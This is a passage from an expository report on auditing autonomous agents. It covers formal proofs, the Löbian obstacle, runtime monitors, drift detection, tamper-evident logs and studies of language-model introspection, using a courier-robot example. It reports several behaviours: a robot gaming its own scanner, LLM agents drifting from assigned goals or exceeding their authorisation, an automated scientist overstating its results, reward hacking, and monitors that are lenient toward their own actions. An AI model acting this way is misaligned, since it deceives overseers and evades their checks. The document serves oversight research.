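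*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same kind of agent, partly because the model checker examines the code that the agent will run. This happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down. An agent can also do some of this checking itself. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes one that uses a probabilistic model checker during operation to assess the consequences of its choices. This is close to a self-audit, but the results are only as accurate as the model that the agent queries.

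### Learned policies

The courier that runs on a neural network has no list of beliefs and goals to check. Engineers can still prove limited statements about its outputs, for instance that it always brakes when its sensors report an obstacle within a metre. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved statements of roughly this kind about networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had only 300 neurons, and the computation these proofs require can grow very quickly with network size.

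We also learn little about the effective goal from these statements. A proof that the CoinRun agent never jumps into lava would hold whether the agent pursued the coin or the wall. A proof that the second courier tracks U would have to cover whole rounds and their results, so it would need a model of the town as well as the network. Without such a proof, engineers have to rely on behavioural probes.

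### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it tracks its coded objective. Agents that run an auditor's algorithm on themselves are enough to prove this, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It concerns properties of what programs compute, not how they are written or how long they take. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

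The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a procedure D that could always decide whether an agent tracks U. Take a courier program T that does track U, and any other program H. Now build an agent that works in two stages:

1. Run H and ignore whatever it outputs.
2. If H stops, behave exactly like T.

If H stops, the agent behaves like T and tracks U. If H runs forever, the agent never leaves the depot and doesn't track U. So by asking D about this agent, we could find out whether H stops. Since H could be any program, D would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. (If a robot that never does anything counted as tracking U, the same argument would work with a program that doesn't track U in place of T.)

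The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for *every* program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. It also allows a procedure that answers "don't know" when a program is too complicated, or one that accepts only programs written in a restricted style that makes them easy to analyse.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to programs with a fixed amount of memory, since one could in principle run through all their states. The courier's planner always stops after half a second, so it can receive only finitely many inputs, and an engineer could in principle test them all. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For real robots, the number of cases is usually a more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem.

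### Can an agent trust its own proofs?

Suppose the courier may replace its planner, but only after proving that the replacement is safe. The new version will follow the same rule when it considers later replacements. Both versions use the same system of axioms and rules, T. Before approving the new version, the old one needs to know that whatever the new one proves safe really will be safe. For that, it would like to prove, for every statement φ about safety:

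If T proves φ, then φ is true.

By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, T can prove this statement about φ only if it can already prove φ. The old version therefore can't give the new one general approval in advance, and would have to check each future proof separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper on agents that build successors like themselves.

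The same problem affects a self-audit. The courier can check any particular proof line by line, but it can't prove in T that T never leads to a false conclusion. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Even if a system did prove its own consistency, the proof wouldn't be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

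The simplest remedy is for each version of the agent to use a stronger formal system than its successor. The old version can then prove that the new one's system is sound, but the agent's reasoning gets weaker with each replacement. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* discusses *parametric polymorphism*, a more elaborate method meant to avoid this weakening. The agent reasons with an unspecified number κ and trusts its successor to reason with κ − 1. Because κ has no fixed value, the agent cannot tell at any particular generation that κ has run out. But in at least one formal version of this method, the successors still lose mathematical strength.

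*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent believe its logic is sound without proving it inside that logic. A commenter objected that adding this belief produces a larger system, which assumes the original logic is sound but still can't prove its own soundness. The objection seems right, but it may not matter much to someone who only needs to trust the original logic.

Real machines can't search through infinitely many proofs, but that limit doesn't in itself free them from the problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

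For a delivery robot, it is sensible to keep the proof checker fixed and let only the planner change. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on such agents, similarly suggests assuming a fixed "meta level" while the rest of the system becomes more capable. Isabelle works somewhat like this, with a small core that checks every proof step, so bugs in the much larger tools around it can cause error messages but not false theorems. People still have to trust the core, which they do because it is small enough to examine and many of them have used it, not because it has certified itself.

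Developers can also test each new version instead of relying on proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. An agent that always kept its highest-scoring version could therefore discard a more promising one.

### What a proof takes for granted

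Every proof about a planner depends on a specification, and it is easy to write one that is too weak. A planner that never returns a plan satisfies the specification "Every plan the planner returns reaches the goal." If the engineers also require it to return a plan that reaches the goal whenever one exists, it may still return the worst plan that does so. To audit tracking, the specification has to include U itself, and the program has to calculate U the way the specification defines it. Rounding can cause a mismatch. On most computers, 0.1 × 3 comes out very slightly above 0.3, so two routes that tie in a proof about exact numbers may not tie in the robot.

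The proof also assumes that the world model is correct. The certificate for the trip to the bakery shows that no route on the map is better, but it can't rule out a better route through an alley that the map leaves out. Dennis and colleagues handle this sort of gap well by stating their assumptions in the theorem, so an auditor can ask whether they are true.

Finally, the robot has to execute what the engineers verified. The compiler and processor must translate and run the program correctly, and the motors must follow the plan. Verified compilers and operating-system kernels exist and can reduce the risk in the software. Even if the planner is proved correct, a faulty collision-avoidance routine could still steer the courier past an open gate. Engineers can detect this during operation by comparing planned and actual deliveries.

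## What can an agent detect by monitoring outcomes?

Before each delivery round, the robot's planner stores the outcome it predicts. Afterwards, the outcome monitor calculates the gap between that prediction and the actual deliveries. If the gap persists over many rounds, the robot or an engineer looks for the cause.

Suppose the courier's planner predicts that a round will deliver 10 parcels for 10 units of energy, scoring 9 under U. The robot returns with three parcels still on board. It has used 20 units of energy, so it scores 7 − 2 = 5. The 4-point gap could have several causes.

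### Finding the cause of a gap

| Explanation | Example | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | A burst pipe closes a street for the day | Over later rounds, the gaps average about zero |
| Wrong world model | The map says a hill takes 4 units of energy, but it takes 14 | The robot drives as planned, and the same hill takes too much energy every time |
| Failed action | The collision-avoidance routine steers past open gates | The position log departs from the planned route |
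| Different effective goal | The robot visits its usual addresses | By the robot's own map, another plan would have scored higher under U |

The position log is the easiest thing to check, because the engineer needs only one day's log to see whether the robot went where it planned to go. Telling bad luck from a faulty map takes longer, because the engineer has to wait for the robot to climb the hill again.

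A robot whose effective goal differs from U may produce no gap between predicted and actual outcomes. For example, the robot that visits its usual addresses could correctly predict its score of 4 on the day with parcels for three new houses. To notice the problem, the monitor also has to compare the outcome with what U requires, which here is the 6.8 that a round through the new street would have scored.

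Even then, the planner may have run out of time before it considered the new street. An engineer can test this by rerunning that morning's planning with a limit of one minute instead of half a second. The planner will probably find the better round if time was the problem, but it won't if it was never searching for such a round.

### Requirements that a monitor can check

Some requirements are yes-or-no rules, and engineers can generate monitors for these automatically. In *runtime verification*, they write the rule in a formal language, and software turns it into a small program that checks the system as it runs. A common choice of language is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which describes what must happen over time. Its formulas concern runs that never end, but a monitor only ever sees the part of a run that has happened so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for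 LTL and TLTL*, therefore give the monitor three possible verdicts:

- *Violated*, if no continuation of the run could meet the requirement.
- *Satisfied*, if every continuation would meet it.
- *Inconclusive*, in all other cases.

Which verdicts are possible depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Can a finite run violate it? | Can a finite run satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The battery never goes flat | Yes | No |
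| The robot delivers parcel 7 at some point | No | Yes |
| The robot doesn't drive until it has finished its brake test | Yes | Yes |
| Deliveries recur forever | No | No |

The third requirement resembles an example from Bauer and colleagues, in which nothing bad is allowed to happen before a program calls its start-up function. If the robot drives before finishing the test, the verdict is "violated" whatever it does later. Once it finishes the test without having driven, the verdict is "satisfied" and the monitor can switch off.

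No finite run can show whether the fourth is met, because a robot that has delivered parcels every day for ten years might stop tomorrow, and one that has stood idle all that time might start and never stop. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example of a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often. *On monitoring linear temporal properties* classifies all LTL requirements by which verdicts a finite run can produce.

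Some methods for checking software before it runs use the fact that a machine with finite memory could in principle repeat the same loop forever if it returns to exactly the same state. Bauer and colleagues explain that a monitor usually can't do this because it observes only a few of the system's variables, so two moments that look the same may differ in other ways. For example, the courier may be at the depot with an empty hold every evening while its motor gets steadily more worn.

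*The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* splits the inconclusive verdict in two so that it gives some information. For the rule that a robot eventually delivers every parcel it loads, the verdict would be "possibly violated" while a parcel is on board and "possibly satisfied" when the hold is empty. Neither verdict is final, but an owner who sees "possibly violated" for a week has reason to check the hold.

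The courier's engineers could also replace "forever" with a deadline, such as a delivery at least every two hours during working hours. A monitor can detect a missed deadline. But this changes the rule, because a robot that takes one three-hour break during working hours and then delivers parcels forever violates the new rule while still satisfying the old one.

Runtime verification needs no model of the robot, so it works equally well on the courier that runs on a neural network. It also usually takes little computation. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for a collection of real-world specifications, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. But each monitor covers only the run it observes, whereas a model checker covers all possible runs.

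### Slow drift

The objective U is to get a high score, which is harder to turn into a yes-or-no rule. An engineer could require a score of at least 8 every day, but a robot that works well will sometimes score lower. A robot whose performance is slowly getting worse will also still reach 8 on many days.

The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls until they amount to something. Each day, the monitor calculates how far the score fell below its expected value, in standard deviations. It subtracts a small *allowance* k, which stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and adds the result to a running total S:

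new S = max(0, old S + shortfall − k)

When S exceeds the alarm level h, the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the courier normally averages 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and the allowance is 0.25:

| Day | Score | Shortfall | Shortfall − 0.25 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 9.4 | −0.4 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

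The good score on day 2 would take S below zero, so the monitor resets it to zero. Without the reset, a robot's good month could lower S so far that the monitor would miss a bad month afterwards.

Now suppose a fault lowers the robot's average by 0.5 standard deviations, to 8.5. S then rises by about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per day. With an alarm level of 8, the alarm comes after roughly 8 / 0.25 = 32 days. Lowering the alarm level shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. If the daily scores are independent and follow a bell curve, an approximation by David Siegmund gives the average time between false alarms for a healthy robot:

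| Alarm level | Rough delay after the fault | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 days | 80 days |
| 8 | 32 days | 740 days |
| 12 | 48 days | 5,700 days |

A simpler monitor would raise an alarm whenever a single day's score fell three standard deviations below average. It would also give a false alarm about once every 740 days, but would take about 160 days on average to detect the same fault. The owner of a fleet can detect a shared software fault even sooner, because eight robots with the fault produce 32 observations in four days.

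The single-day rule is better at catching sudden failures, which some agents are prone to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which such agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered. It makes sense to use both tests for agents like these.

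The test also needs a fixed standard of comparison, because many robots update their world models as they learn. If the courier's motor wears out gradually, the robot may learn to predict lower scores, and the gap between its predictions and its results will stay near zero while its performance declines. So the monitor should also compare today's scores with a record from when the robot was known to work well, adjusted for the number of parcels and the weather.

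### Checking actions before the robot takes them

An agent can also use a monitor to reject bad actions before taking them. Wallace (2005), in *S-Assess*, calls this behavioural self-assessment. He assumes that the agent's knowledge is faulty, so the agent checks its actions against a separate model of correct behaviour rather than its own preferences. The model is a tree of goals and actions, with rules about which are compulsory and the order they may come in. In one example, a simulated fighter pilot has to destroy the enemy's lead aircraft before the wingman.

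The agent first lists its options and ranks them. Before the agent chooses, S-Assess adds each option to a record of what the agent has done and checks whether the result still fits the model. S-Assess removes the options that don't fit, and the agent picks the highest-ranked of the rest. If none remain, the agent can choose to do nothing, try a more general set of ideas or ask a human.

Wallace tested this on a simple agent that had to get, prepare and eat food using six basic actions. To imitate programming errors, he let the agent propose actions in any order, so it might preheat the oven repeatedly. He wrote six models of correct behaviour, some stricter than others, and ran the task 50 times with each. The agent's behaviour fitted the model in all 300 runs.

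A filter that removes every forbidden option should pass this small test. Writing the model is harder. Wallace says it must be simpler than the agent's own knowledge, or the people writing it will make the same sort of mistakes again. He suggests building it automatically from observations of experts, who often can't explain what they do. Such a model could require the courier robot to scan each parcel before leaving the depot. But it wouldn't identify the best round under U, so the robot could follow every rule and still choose a very bad one.

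### Goal drift in language-model agents

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how well language-model agents stick to a goal over a long task. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails, such as a complaint from a pension fund about its returns, then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ever telling it to switch.

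The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, average scores over 20 random seeds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

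In a harder version, the agent had to make money first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. The agents were generally worse at selling their old, polluting stocks than at buying the right new ones, so a monitor that logged only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

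Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. They replaced those actions with random text and found that the agents most prone to drift also tended to copy the random text, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The models recovered more easily in a second setting, where they had to put hospital patients in order.

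If an agent states the wrong goal when asked, that is a useful warning, but a correct answer is weak evidence that it is acting on that goal. In the first of the two studies, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal at the end. In the second, many models identified the right goal and still didn't sell the stocks that conflicted with it.

Distinguishing a changed goal from a simple mistake is difficult here too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow across twelve consecutive tasks. In one experiment, the rule favoured speed over security, while comments in the code argued for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in all ten runs. A second language model, used to check for deliberate violations, judged that the agent had explicitly planned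 them. In another experiment, without such comments, two agents broke a different rule more often over time, but the checking model didn't find the same signs of planning. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these agents may just have failed to follow the rule.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two further causes that a single drift score would combine. The goal may no longer be in the text the agent is working with, or the agent may still have the goal but apply it to the wrong object. If a language model ran the courier and had to keep the baker's parcel cold, it might forget about cooling, or it might cool the florist's parcel instead. Reminding it of the instruction would help with the first error, but to avoid the second it would need a reliable record of which parcel is the baker's.

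Task success can hide all of this. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Qwen models completed at least 90% of their tasks but exceeded their authorisation at rates of 43% to 61%. *BizAgentBench* (2026) separately checks whether an agent reaches its goal, follows the required process and leaves protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting all three requirements in 64.0% of runs.

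Catching drift while it happens is harder than measuring it afterwards, because each step may look reasonable by itself, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers also have no agreed criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives. The courier's engineers do have a criterion. If the robot changes its route because of roadworks, they can use U to calculate whether the new route was an improvement.

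### When the score itself is wrong

All these methods depend on accurate measurements. If the courier uses its delusion box, it waves one parcel at the door scanner all day. Its planner predicts 500 beeps and the scanner records 500, so the monitor finds no gap. The cumulative sum also stays at zero, because the robot's score is as high as it has ever been. If U is supposed to count parcels behind customers' doors, both the robot and the monitor are tracking the wrong quantity.

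A score can also mislead without any tampering. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, was given the task of reducing the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed more computation. The system still claimed "improved training efficiency" in its paper, citing accuracy as the main evidence. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a second agent reviewing the paper won't catch this sort of mistake if it uses the same measure.

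The courier robot's owner needs a measurement that the robot can't influence. The depot can count the parcels that leave and those that come back. If ten were waiting in the morning and ten are still there in the evening, the robot has delivered none, whatever its scanner recorded. The owner can also check the robot's energy figures against the meter on the charging station. Asking customers to confirm deliveries on the robot's own touchscreen would be less useful, since the robot controls the touchscreen too.

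Independent checks can detect a problem by sampling. Suppose 10% of the logged deliveries are false and the owner phones five randomly chosen customers a day. The chance that all five calls miss the problem on a given day is about 59%, but the chance of missing it ten days in a row is about 0.5%.

Complete logs also let an auditor check rules that nobody thought of at the time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. One missing field can cause the third result. If the courier's log records the time of each delivery but not the place, nobody can use it to check whether the parcels went to the right addresses, however many deliveries it lists. Waiting won't add the missing places to the log, though it may change an inconclusive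 verdict from a runtime monitor.

Logs also need protection against later changes. Nian and colleagues rank the options from no protection, to logs that allow only new entries, to *hash-chained* and digitally signed logs. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. A signature lets outsiders check the log without trusting the robot. In their tests, checking each action before it happened and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

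This protection doesn't cover what happened before the robot made the entry. If the robot logged 500 false deliveries by waving a parcel at its scanner, a signed log will preserve those false records, and someone will still have to count the parcels at the depot to detect them.

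## Does an agent audit itself better than an outsider can?

The courier robot's memory contains much more than its log, which holds only what somebody decided to record. Suppose the robot failed to deliver the florist's parcel on Tuesday, and an inspector arrives on Friday to find out why. The inspector sees only the route and the undelivered parcel. The robot may still have the list of rounds its planner considered on Tuesday morning, with their scores, and so be able to see that the planner ran out of time before it reached any round that included the florist. The robot can also audit itself after every round, while the inspector comes once a month.

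But the robot does this audit with the same map and code for calculating U. If the map understates how much energy a hill takes, the robot will recalculate Tuesday's round, get the same score and approve it. A robot with the wrong effective goal could audit itself even less reliably, because a neural network that has learned to visit the usual addresses may also have learned to rate such rounds highly.

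The robot would lose much of its advantage if it sent the planner's list to the inspector every evening. It would keep an advantage only if it knew something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence couldn't work out. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and people seem to have it about their own headaches. A courier robot with a handwritten planner has none, because anyone with a copy of its program and data can calculate whatever it can. The same is true in principle of a neural network, but its weights are very hard for outsiders to interpret, so it would be useful if the network could describe what they can't read, and experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

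### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then reported how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would influence their own judgements.

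| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers did just as well there, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common theories about what influences people, which are sometimes right.

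The experiment compares group averages over only five details, so its results wouldn't show whether an individual reader knew exactly why she liked the applicant. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a judgement instead of asking afterwards. A robot that saves its planner's list as it plans avoids this delay.

### Language models predicting their own answers

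Researchers can test a language model more strictly than they can test a person, because they can train an outsider on the model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, without letting them write the answer first. For example, a model might have to say whether the next number it would give in a sequence was even or odd.

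At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained second models to predict the first, using the same number of facts about the first models' behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

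The models still struggled to predict long outputs, such as stories. The mechanism may also be simple. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might silently compute its answer and then report a property of it, much as the courier's engineers run a copy of the robot to see which route it takes. This would show what the model is about to do without explaining why.

The large differences between Llama and GPT-4o could also explain Llama's advantage. A fairer comparison would use an outsider nearly identical to the model it predicts. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They took pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical and measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability. Separately, they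 asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and that a model had no further advantage when predicting itself. A second experiment, on predicting words, led to the same conclusion. This doesn't refute the earlier result, which depended on training models to predict themselves, because Song and colleagues did no such training. But it does make the 17-point gap harder to interpret, since GPT-4o was not closely similar to Llama.

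### Stating an unwritten objective

A self-audit of the courier that runs on a neural network would also need to report what objective the network is pursuing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters who each chose between two options, such as two condos in Macbeth's case. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without ever showing them the weights, much like teaching the courier an energy weight through examples alone.

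The models then made new choices on behalf of the characters, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the original models, which had never learned the characters' preferences, correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

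These models could describe their own preferences with some accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that they could do so better than an outsider. Plunkett and colleagues compared them with models that lacked those preferences, not with an outsider who had seen the choices. Such an outsider could do extremely well, because the researchers judged accuracy against preferences they had estimated from the choices.

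A partial replication found that an accurate self-report can arrive long after the behaviour. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models of various sizes on similar choices. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to regain accurate self-reports during the main comparison. In another run with that model, they compared two points in its training:

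| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of its reports with its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

An owner who tested only the model's choices would have seen a modest improvement and had no reason to suspect that its early reports were nearly worthless.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a way to tell from a network's internals whether it was reporting accurately. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 accurate models, compared with 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. An outsider might someday use such a test to decide whether to believe an agent's self-audit. So far it has worked on models that the researchers built to differ in how accurately they report.

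### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general

The broadest comparison so far is Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how nine model versions from six companies, three of them also run with extra reasoning, behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each of various school and university subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its own rates, and asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". These are the correlations with what the model really did:

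| Information provided | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI in general | Outside prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10, from other models' reports about themselves |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | Not reported | 0.28, from a separate model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35, from other models' predictions about themselves |

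More information helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The separate model's lead over the models reading their own records is more convincing (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.19). The study detected no advantage for the three most advanced models over the smaller ones at direct self-report.

In some evaluations the models behaved differently from one another, so they may have had something distinctive to know about themselves. On one test of whether agents follow a company's policies, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. But predicting behaviour on a long task from its description is difficult for anyone, so failing to do so doesn't necessarily show a lack of self-knowledge.

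The models' predictions, like those of the readers of the job file, seem to have come from a general theory. Their estimates were also more favourable for themselves than for AI in general. In evaluations where a high rate was harmful, a model's estimate of its own rate was 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on a model's own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

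Other researchers are more optimistic. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, although the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier work, including the 2024 experiments, as evidence that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but not as evidence that they are aware of how they reach their answers.

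Part of the disagreement may arise because some questions are about a single answer and others are about a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its computation already contains something about the answer it would give, and that training can teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations isn't present in any one computation. If they are right, the network courier might learn to predict this morning's route and still be unable to say how often it prefers its usual addresses to a better round. An audit of tracking needs that rate, because tracking depends on what an agent does across many situations.

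Outsiders don't always benefit from looking inside a network either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI investigators transcripts of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two parameters, originally named "max" and "min", reduced this to 1 of 30. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity didn't make the investigators' predictions more accurate than the transcript alone. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that an outsider who can run the model can test an edit instead of predicting its effect.

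### Auditors that make the same mistakes

An outside audit is most valuable when the auditor's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Suppose the courier plans 10 bad rounds in every 1,000, and an independent auditor misses 10% of bad rounds. One bad round in 1,000 then gets through. Now suppose that 60% of the bad rounds come from errors in the map, and the auditor uses the same map. It misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

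share missed = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

More than six bad rounds in 1,000 get through. Adding a second auditor with the same map barely helps, because even a perfect one would miss the 60%.

Having different people write the auditor might avoid this. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that idea. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a program and accepting the majority's answer, assuming the versions would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor.

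Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that they had tested extensively. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while the individual failure rates would predict only about 126 if failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two cases. The result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that failures were independent.

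Some programmers made the same mistake when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. They checked whether the angle at one point was 180 degrees and forgot that it could also be zero. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected versions from both universities, so including programmers from a second university did not prevent these faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

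The experiment used students and one fairly small program. Running several versions may still improve reliability, and Knight and Leveson don't claim otherwise, but the improvement would be smaller than the assumption of independence predicts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that versions are independent when the software must be extremely reliable.

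The same problem is likely to affect language models that audit each other. An auditor built from the agent's own model has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. A model from another company may be less independent than it looks. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, which measured reward hacking, the average behaviour of other models predicted where a given model would misbehave with a correlation of 0.89. They did not test auditing, but models that take the same shortcuts may also overlook them in each other's work.

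### Going easy on one's own work

A model can also judge an action more leniently because the action appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had language models check actions for errors or risks in four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The same action appeared either in the model's own earlier turn or in a new conversation, where a user presented it. The models more often failed to report bad actions when the action was in their own earlier turn.

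Telling a model that it had written the action didn't cause the bias by itself. The action's position in the conversation mattered, so starting a new conversation is an easy precaution, though it won't remove blind spots that come from the model's training. Developers also need to test a monitor in the setup they will use. Khullar and colleagues warn that many developers test monitors on prepared examples, which makes the monitors look more reliable than they will be when judging their own actions.

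### Three ways to arrange an audit

The courier's owner could have the robot audit itself, have a copy of its software audit it from the depot, or use a system that other engineers built on a different design.

| | Self-audit | Audit by a copy | Audit by a different system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything in memory, at any moment | Everything at the time of copying, then whatever the robot sends | Whatever the robot sends |
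| Independence | Shares nearly every fault | Shares faults in the code, map and training, but not worn hardware | Shares faults in the specification and in any common data |
| Best at detecting | Searches that ran out of time, failed actions | Damage or changes since copying, effects of editing U | A wrong map, errors in calculating U |

The copy avoids the paradox of a robot that defies its own predictions, provided the robot doesn't see the result. A different system can also reason from stronger axioms than the robot's, which gets around the Löbian obstacle.

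A different design doesn't guarantee independence, however. If both teams buy their street map from the same supplier, the auditor will approve every round that follows the supplier's mistakes. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. For the courier, this could mean giving the auditor energy figures from the charging station's meter instead of the robot's map.

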